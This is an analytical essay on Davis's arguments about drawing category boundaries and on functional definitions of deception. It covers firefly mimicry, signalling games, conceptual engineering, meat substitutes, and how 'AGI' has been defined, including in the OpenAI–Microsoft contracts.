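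Davis still counts this as deception, which he defines there as communication that systematically makes a listener's predictions less accurate. Philosophers call such accounts functional because they depend on what a signal does and can apply to animals or computer programs. One commenter observed that the listener would never have relied on these reports if the reporter had explained what he was trying to report. This repeats the objection about openness, which seems right in this example.

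In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* (2020), Davis adds the requirement that the sender benefit. A signal is deceptive if it lowers the probability that the receiver assigns to the true state of the world and this benefits the sender. A benefit is anything that makes the behaviour more likely to recur, so the requirement separates deception from accidents.

His test case is a firefly approaching a new patch of forest, which holds a mate with probability 1/3, holds a predator with probability 1/6, and is otherwise empty. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. Then a predator evolves that copies the flash. The approaching firefly lowers its probability of a predator from 1/6 to zero and gets eaten, which is deception by the definition. But suppose that fireflies adapt over many generations and come to take a flash as meaning a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability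 1/3. When a predator flashes, the firefly now raises its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. That is a change in the right direction, so by the definition the predator is no longer deceiving the firefly.

The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept this result. Davis does not want to, and turns to a proposal by two other philosophers, Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, that a signal gets its meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. Fireflies and their mates both gain when they find each other, so the flash means "mate", and a predator that uses it is exploiting that meaning. On this account BLEGG means a real blegg, because the factory's machines need to classify objects the same way, and the engineer exploits that shared classification. The proposal supports Davis's argument well when someone stretches an established word, but less well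 when someone coins a new one, which has no earlier meaning to exploit.

Commenters found a different fault in the definition. Suppose 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether he is good and he says yes. If he is an evil liar, your probability that he is one has risen from 2 to about 4 per cent, so the definition doesn't count his answer as deceptive. But your probability that he is good has risen from 49 to 96 per cent, which is what he wanted. Another commenter imagined someone searching for an object that could lie in any of four directions. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way, and the rest point the opposite way. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3. She still walks south, because her probability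 for south has risen to 2/3. In both examples the lie works even though the listener knows exactly how common liars are.

The same reasoning applies to the receipts. If half of the seller's bars are silver, a buyer who sees "gold" beside a silver bar lowers her probability that it is silver from 1/2 to 1/3. As long as she can't see the serial number, her prediction gets worse even though she knows how often the seller lies, and even if he has told her about his odd definition. So Davis is right that disclosure doesn't make every use of a misleading label harmless.

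But it does take away most of the profit. A buyer who pays what she expects the bars to be worth will value each "gold" bar as two thirds of a gold bar and one third of a silver one. Sixty of those and 20 silver bars sell for the same total as 40 gold and 40 silver bars, which is what an honest receipt would have earned. The seller gains on the silver bars labeled "gold" and loses the same amount on the real gold bars. An unnatural category is profitable when some listeners haven't adjusted to it, like the factory's accounts department, which pays $2 for every BLEGG message whatever the object contains.

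### When both sides agree to a vague code

In *Deception as Cooperation*, the philosopher Manolo Martínez (2019) raises a harder problem for functional accounts. He examines a game that Skyrms used to illustrate deception. It resembles the signalling games O'Connor studied, except that the sender and receiver don't want quite the same things. The game has three equally likely states, and each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

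| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The sender does best to use one signal for states 1 and 2, in effect grouping them into a broad category to steer the receiver's choice. The receiver can't tell the two states apart, so she chooses act 3, which gives her a certain 8, while guessing between acts 1 and 2 would give her 5 on average. The sender gets 10 instead of the 2 he would get with full disclosure.

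Skyrms calls this signal deceptive because, in state 1, it makes state 2 look more likely. By Davis's definition it isn't, since the probability of the true state also rises, from 1/3 to 1/2. Martínez constructs a compromise code that does include deceptive signals by Davis's definition. The sender mixes his signals so that the average payoffs are 7.33 for him and 9.33 for the receiver, halfway between the arrangements that are best for each of them. One of his signals leads the receiver to choose act 3. It usually means state 1, but he sometimes sends it in state 2, where it lowers the probability of state 2 from 33 to 30 per cent and earns him 10 instead of 2. Two partners could have agreed on this code as a fair bargain despite its deceptive signals, so Martínez concludes that one should judge the whole code and not its separate signals. He adds that a receiver can also pressure a sender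 by refusing to perform the acts he wants.

Davis replied in November 2021 in *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*. He grants that people with different interests will bargain over what their words reveal. But he is willing to say that a single word in a shared code can be deceptive, or even wrong, because we can still distinguish maps that reflect what matters for a decision from maps designed to control what other people decide. His example is a health agency that advises the public against buying masks so that doctors will have enough. One commenter replied that the agency would lose its credibility and so have less influence in the next emergency. Another thought that deceivers exploit the honest majority, because most speakers use the code to inform and listeners can't easily tell who doesn't. Listeners must then either put up with some deception or trust everyone less.

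Describing deceivers as parasites fits the engineer and the firefly's predator, but not two partners who have knowingly settled on a vague code. Davis can call their code deceptive only by using the word more broadly than most people do. By his own standard that is a drawback, because a listener who hears "deception" will expect that somebody doesn't know the code is vague.

He also suggests, in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, that a code containing enough deception must collapse into noise. Martínez had already presented counterexamples in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), where deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent while information still gets through. The functional approach still has defenders. *Deception as Mimicry* answers some recent objections to it by treating deception as a form of mimicry, as in Davis's firefly story.

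### Redefining "funny"

Davis thinks the most likely reason to prefer a worse category in one's private thinking is to fool oneself. He calls this wireheading, which means making one's picture of the world look good instead of improving the world. His example is a man who is sad that people don't find him funny. "Funny" is a vague word, tastes differ, and only creatures with something like human minds would want the concept at all, so the man may decide he is free to define it to include his own jokes. Davis has him reason that no rule of rationality forbids this and that human decency favours it, a parody of Alexander's remark about saving a life with a slightly strange category.

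Davis points out that the man wants what the word "funny" already refers to, not the word itself. If the new definition cheers him up, that is because he still partly has the old meaning in mind. Being "funny" in the new sense wouldn't comfort him if he forgot the old meaning entirely or kept the two meanings clearly separate.

The redefinition also makes the man less likely to improve by practising in front of a mirror or studying how great comedians time their delivery, because nothing is wrong under his new concept of humour. In a discussion shortly before the essay appeared, Davis called distorting a map for the sake of other goals "really bad AI design" because a system that does so damages its own ability to check whether its actions are making things better.

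Davis admits that the line between improving the map and improving the world isn't always clear, because maps are also part of the world. In 2019 he assumed that the title "Vice President of Sorting" is a signal about the job, which would make it misleading. But one could also treat the title as a feature of the job, like the colour of a blegg, and a colour can't be a lie. Davis thinks it is safe to treat words as signals in most cases, so he considers changing a title without changing the work probably deceptive. He declines to say whether the unfunny man is *rational* to cheer himself up, because the answer would depend only on where one draws the boundary of "rational".

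## Coordination, shared values and contested words

Davis allows one honest reason to use a category that predicts badly, which is that people sometimes need to agree with one another more than they need to be right. He made this argument in a follow-up to *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, before the 2021 essay. It relies on the Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, a choice that people who cannot confer will each expect the others to make.

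### One easy test for everybody

Davis imagines two partners who must sort points drawn from two clusters, A and B. Each point has forty features with values from 1 to 4. Low values are more common in A and high values in B, but they overlap so much that no single feature is enough to identify a point's cluster with certainty. Someone who saw all forty features would almost never be wrong, but each partner sees only one, and they see different ones. One might see a 2 on the ninth feature and guess A, while the other sees a 3 on the twenty-seventh feature of the same point and guesses B.

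Davis then adds a forty-first feature, which is either 0 or 1. Three quarters of the points in A have a 0, and three quarters of those in B have a 1. Observing it triples the odds in favour of one cluster, which Davis expresses as

log₂((3/4) / (1/4)) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of evidence

Any one of the other features supplies about 1.18 bits on average, measured by how far the odds move. By mutual information, which Davis used for job titles, the figures are 0.19 and 0.12. If both partners can see the forty-first feature, they may do best to define an "A" as anything with a 0 for that feature, even though a quarter of the points they call "A" will come from B.

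Davis's probabilities also show what the partners gain, if the two clusters are equally large:

| How the partners classify a point | Chance that a given partner is wrong | Chance that they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses a different one of the forty features | 31% | 43% |
| Both use the forty-first feature | 25% | 0 |
| Both see all forty features | under 1% | 0 |

The shared test predicts worse than the natural clusters, but the partners cannot observe enough to use those clusters, and no other single feature predicts better. So this is hardly an exception to Davis's thesis. He mentions in passing a bleaker version that is a real exception, in which people settle on the feature that stands out, even though some others predict better, because they had no chance to agree on a better one.

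Davis's everyday example is the age of majority. Fitness to vote or sign a contract depends on judgement and experience, not age itself. But people would argue endlessly about who is mature, whereas anyone can calculate an age from a date of birth. The drawback is that the law withholds rights from some capable fourteen-year-olds and grants them to some foolish adults. One commenter replied that the law can be more precise than this, since some minors gain adult rights through legal emancipation, and that people often settle for less precision than they could achieve.

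When no simple measurement is available, people can defer to an authority. Most shoppers take "Grade AA" eggs to be whichever eggs the US Department of Agriculture certifies as such. People can also let each person be the authority on which category they belong to. Davis borrows Yudkowsky's fable of an underground society split over the colour of the unseen sky. Its two tribes, the Blues and the Greens, also differ over taxes, divorce and much else. Nobody can describe all those differences, so people just ask each other which tribe they belong to.

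Once a label brings benefits, some people will arrange to pass such tests without having the qualities the label stood for. Davis thinks this happened to job titles in finance, where nearly everyone is now a vice president. A category that people adopted honestly in order to coordinate can thus become misleading even though nobody has moved its official boundary.

### Money and borders

TAG, a commenter on the 2019 essay, thought Davis had conceded too much to keep his thesis. Davis had asked why anyone would want a model that predicts worse. "Because you are doing something other than prediction," TAG answered. Davis asked for an example and promised either to show that it was really prediction, coordination, deception (including self-deception) or a self-fulfilling prophecy, or to admit that his thesis needed more work. TAG asked why coordination and self-fulfilling prophecies were not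 exceptions already. TAG argued that to save the thesis, Davis would have to show that these exceptions were minor or undesirable, but that coordination is extremely valuable. People can also make predictions about money, TAG added, but that isn't what money is for.

Another commenter agreed that there was a "pretty gaping hole" where a discussion of coordination should be. Davis pointed to his work on Schelling categories, which the commenter had read and forgotten. That work answers the general complaint about coordination, but not the more specific complaint that the 2021 essay had brushed aside real borders. A reader of that essay was also disappointed by this, because where a nation's border lies is an important question in its own right.

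Davis's description of a border makes the omission odd. He says that a government's territory has something to do with Schelling points over who gives orders to soldiers and police. If so, a border is a coordinating category that people also use to make predictions, such as whose police will come when they call. Those predictions come true because everybody makes them. Drawing a border for a sentimental reason doesn't make it misleading. For example, once the two sides had agreed on Turkey's exclave inside Syria, a visitor who expected to find Turkish guards there would have been right.

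Davis noted that self-fulfilling prophecies are not inaccurate, but admitted that he wasn't sure he understood the theory of them yet. They are therefore not examples of people choosing worse predictions, though they do undermine the view that clusters exist before the words for them. One commenter defended a weaker version of that view using chess, where whoever writes the rulebook invents the facts but could still describe them badly, for instance by calling rooks a type of pawn. That seems right, but it only constrains how people describe an institution once they have it, and Davis offers no test for which institutions to create.

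### The neural fireplace

A commenter on the 2021 essay proposed an exception that involves neither coordination problems nor institutions. Suppose homes have wood-burning and electric fireplaces, and someone invents a "neural fireplace" that makes everyone in the house hallucinate a fire. Most people find it as good as the others, so when they ask an architect for "a fireplace", the architect installs whichever device is cheapest. The word now covers very different objects, but nobody is deceiving anybody. The commenter suggested that "trans women are women" might work similarly, by signalling that people in some community treat the two groups alike for most purposes. That signal could be false, but it would then misrepresent the community's values, and checking it would require investigating those values.

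Davis agreed that the three devices form a cluster for someone who cares only about the experience. He said his thesis is that people should argue for the wider word on those grounds, not because the head of Neural Fireplaces, Inc. is a friend who will be sad otherwise.

The commenter couldn't see a difference between these two arguments. Being something our friend wants us to treat as a fireplace is also a feature that an object can have, and it matters to people who care about him. After either change, a listener who hears "fireplace" can no longer count on real heat and light.

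Davis answered that the friend presumably wants to run a company that makes things people want, and a new definition won't give him one. He also called such categories "thin", meaning that they rest on a decreed feature that predicts nothing else. He illustrates this with the title Vice President of Sorting. If the title implies nothing about pay or authority, it is hard to see why anyone would want it, unless they are still thinking of what it used to imply.

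The number of features in a definition doesn't decide whether a category is thin in this sense. Davis had earlier borrowed Alexander's joke word "eargreyish", for grey animals with big ears, which lumps mice with elephants and so lets a dishonest debater "prove" that mice are huge. Wei Dai, another regular on the forum, imagined a predator that prey can escape only if they are grey, which it sees poorly, and have big ears to hear it coming. An ecologist studying which species will survive would find "eargreyish" useful, and it would be a good category by Davis's standard too, because the two features would predict a third, survival.

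In a final reply, the fireplace commenter suggested that the friend might be content to make money from people's affection, and his customers happy to buy on those terms. The new definition would then get him what he wants without giving anyone a false belief. The commenter wondered whether this was the real disagreement between Davis and Alexander, who had defended a strange boundary on humane grounds. Alexander might think that many transgender people would be satisfied if others used their preferred category out of care, while Davis thinks they want the description to be true. The exchange ends there, without an answer from Davis.

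In the *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, a commenter called TekhneMakre saw nothing wrong with naming the cluster of people who want others to treat them as women. Davis accepts second senses of a word if they cause no confusion. He granted that even a thin cluster defined by what sad people want could share the word, provided that speakers are "scrupulously careful to disambiguate", but he doubted that most of them would be. Here he objects to how people behave, no longer to the category itself, and his mathematics can't show whether his suspicion is fair.

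### Can moral gains pay for a worse concept?

Academic philosophers have debated much the same question under the name of conceptual engineering, the project of revising concepts to serve people better. Mona Simion takes a position close to Davis's in *The 'Should' in Conceptual Engineering* (2018). She holds that people should revise a concept only if they have good reason overall and the change causes no "epistemic loss", meaning that it doesn't leave them knowing less about the world.

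Simion's example is the word "deer", which includes roe deer. Up to 90 per cent of roe deer die in their first year, and she supposes that hunting and conservation laws overlook this because they treat all deer alike. This raises the question of whether biologists should stop calling roe deer "deer". She also supposes that excluding red deer from the category would, through some strange chain of causes, make bumblebees live longer and so improve harvests. That seems no reason at all to change what "deer" means. Simion compares it to a demon who threatens to punish you unless you want a cup of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to want the mud but doesn't make it any more desirable. In her view, concepts exist to represent the world, so a benefit to bees cannot make a concept better *as a concept*.

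Simion concedes that revising a perfectly good concept would be permissible if millions of lives were at stake, but says the result would still be a worse concept. She also exempts social kinds such as money, because changing the concept of money changes money itself, so the concept stays accurate. On her account, re-engineering money for the sake of tomato prices in New York would be fine as long as it did no greater harm elsewhere.

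In his doctoral thesis *Naturalness, Amelioration, and Sex* (University of Barcelona, 2022), Valero Alzaga finds her rule too strict. He treats epistemic loss as a matter of degree, so that a concept suffers a loss when a revision leaves it supporting fewer or weaker generalisations. The loss counts against the revision, but moral or practical gains can outweigh it. Small losses are easier to make up for, and everyday concepts can bear more loss than scientific ones. The motive for the revision also matters. New Mexico counts Pluto as a planet partly because its discoverer was based at a university there, which Valero Alzaga clearly considers a weaker reason than justice.

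Valero Alzaga's main case is marriage. When "marriage" covered only a man and a woman, the word probably supported some generalisations about who does the housework and who looks after the children. Including same-sex couples probably weakened those generalisations. He thinks the change was plainly right anyway, but under Simion's rule its legitimacy would depend on whether the word had become less informative. Simion could invoke her exemption for social kinds, but he answers that a social concept can lose predictive power like any other. He doesn't measure the loss, so the example shows what her rule would imply but doesn't establish that the word became less informative.

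Marriage is also an awkward case for Davis. The reformers wanted a wider category for moral reasons, and they argued for it in public, so it's hard to name anyone they deceived. Davis could reply that they argued on the merits, since married couples of either kind share many legal rights and duties. But that only became true when the law changed. Podosky (2018), in *Ideology and normativity*, amends Simion's rule to allow such cases, permitting an epistemic loss when the new concept can influence the world in a way that makes the concept accurate.

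Openness matters here as much as accuracy. Kitsik's *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering* (2022) describes people who try to improve how others think by reshaping their concepts without consulting them, instead of informing or persuading them. Such people may mean well and may even improve their targets' reasoning. Davis's engineer has different aims, but he too relies on nobody asking how the word's meaning has changed.

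### Mimics and the meaning of "meat"

Disputes over a word often begin when something new resembles an old category in some respects. Davis calls it a mimic if an inventor or evolution has shaped it to match an original in many features but not all. In his numerical example, the original is (4, 4, 4, 4, 4) and the mimic is (4, 0, 0, 4, 4). An observer who checks only the first, fourth and fifth coordinates can't tell them apart.

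Some harmless butterflies have evolved the wing markings of a poisonous species, so predators leave them alone. If the poisonous species' markings changed, selection would favor matching changes in the harmless one, but the poisonous species would benefit if its mimic came to look different. This asymmetry explains why "original" and "mimic" are not interchangeable, even though a plot of the two species' features would show only two overlapping groups.

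A mimic deceives only when someone relies on a feature it lacks. Davis imagines feeding the ducks in a park where an inventor is testing lifelike robot ducks. A companion objects that some of the "ducks" are plastic inside and just store the bread. Davis replies that he only wants to watch them swim and quack, and for that purpose they are ducks. Similarly, nobody in a water fight misunderstands "Don't point that gun at me." But calling the robots ducks becomes misleading as soon as someone uses the word to predict what is inside them.

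Meat substitutes illustrate the conflict. A customer who orders a burger and gets a veggie burger will probably complain, and won't be satisfied if the waiter says he should have asked for beef. As substitutes improve, the waiter's answer becomes more plausible, and whoever controls the default meaning of "burger" gains some power over what people eat. If the default changed, customers who want beef would have to say so, while those who don't much mind, or are too shy to object, would eat what they were served. Campaigners against factory farming therefore have a moral incentive to count even poor substitutes as meat, while farmers have a financial incentive to exclude even excellent ones. In the late nineteenth century, dairy farmers pushed for laws requiring margarine to be dyed pink so that nobody could mistake it for butter.

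Davis doesn't discuss the problem that the shy customer poses for his thesis. She knows what is on her plate but eats it because complaining is unpleasant. A new default can thus benefit its promoters by making the old choice more troublesome, without misleading anyone.

Davis says his philosophy can't settle whether taste matters more than texture in deciding what counts as meat, or prove that campaigners would be wrong to stretch the word to spare animals a life of torture. He writes that maybe stretching it would be right if it prevented enormous suffering. He insists only that it "extracts a price that isn't up to us", namely worse predictions. This is close to Simion's concession about millions of lives. It also puts Davis nearer to Valero Alzaga than his tone suggests, since both weigh a loss of accuracy against a moral gain.

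### What counts as AGI?

People have also disputed the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In a comment on the 2019 essay, Benquo (the blogger Ben Hoffman, whom Davis thanks for feedback on it) said that people sometimes redraw boundaries for "local expediency". He thought that in some contexts AGI had come to include what would once have been called a very good machine learning library that can do many of the things humans do. He said this broadened the cause of "AGI alignment" and let it raise more money than it could have under the old definition.

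ChristianKl, another commenter, replied that the wider definition still picks out a cluster, and that nothing in Davis's essay requires anyone to preserve a word's historical meaning. Benquo answered that he wasn't arguing for or against the wider definition, only that one can distinguish changes made for expediency from changes made to describe the world better, and that it is legitimate to track which is which. ChristianKl objected that in the essay Davis plainly tells people what they should do. Neither commenter cited a fundraiser or a donor, so Benquo's claim about money is only an impression.

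His suspicion is also hard to check because the machines have changed along with the word. According to one forum commenter, researchers coined "AGI" when nearly all AI was built by hand for a single task, and they needed a name for the older, more ambitious goal. As ordinary systems became more general, the term became less useful for telling them apart from AGI. Another commenter accepted that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could reasonably count as AGI if the words are taken literally, but wanted to save the term for systems capable of open-ended technological progress without humans, because history would speed up at that point. By 2026 philosophers were disputing whether AGI had already arrived. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Patrick Lin suspected that an argument David Danks had helped to make for AGI's arrival depends crucially on behaviourism,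 the view that one should judge minds by what they do.

Davis judges each usage by which predictions it improves or worsens, and for whom. The wide sense of "AGI" is useful to someone choosing office software, because it means that one system will handle many kinds of task. It is much less useful than the narrow sense to someone trying to predict when machines will take over scientific research. A donor to "AGI alignment" might have either interest. If he gives because he fears machines that could outthink humanity, and the money funds work on ordinary software, the wide sense has misled him, unless he knows what the work is and thinks it will help later.

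In a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, money depended on what counted as "AGI". From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, according to statements collected by Willison (2026). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft also depended on AGI, as the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) explains. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

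OpenAI's position resembles that of the factory engineer whose income depends on how often her machine sends BLEGG. An outsider who heard OpenAI declare AGI would have had to ask how much the announcement reflected the technology and how much it reflected the payments at stake. The expert panel was a sensible remedy, like the official who grades eggs, but the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI, and two rich companies had opposite interests in what that definition should be.

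The agreement Microsoft and OpenAI reached in April 2026 has no AGI clause, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft through 2030 regardless of what its technology can do. The companies replaced a category that required a complicated judgement about machines with fixed dates, much as lawmakers use a fixed age to decide who can vote.
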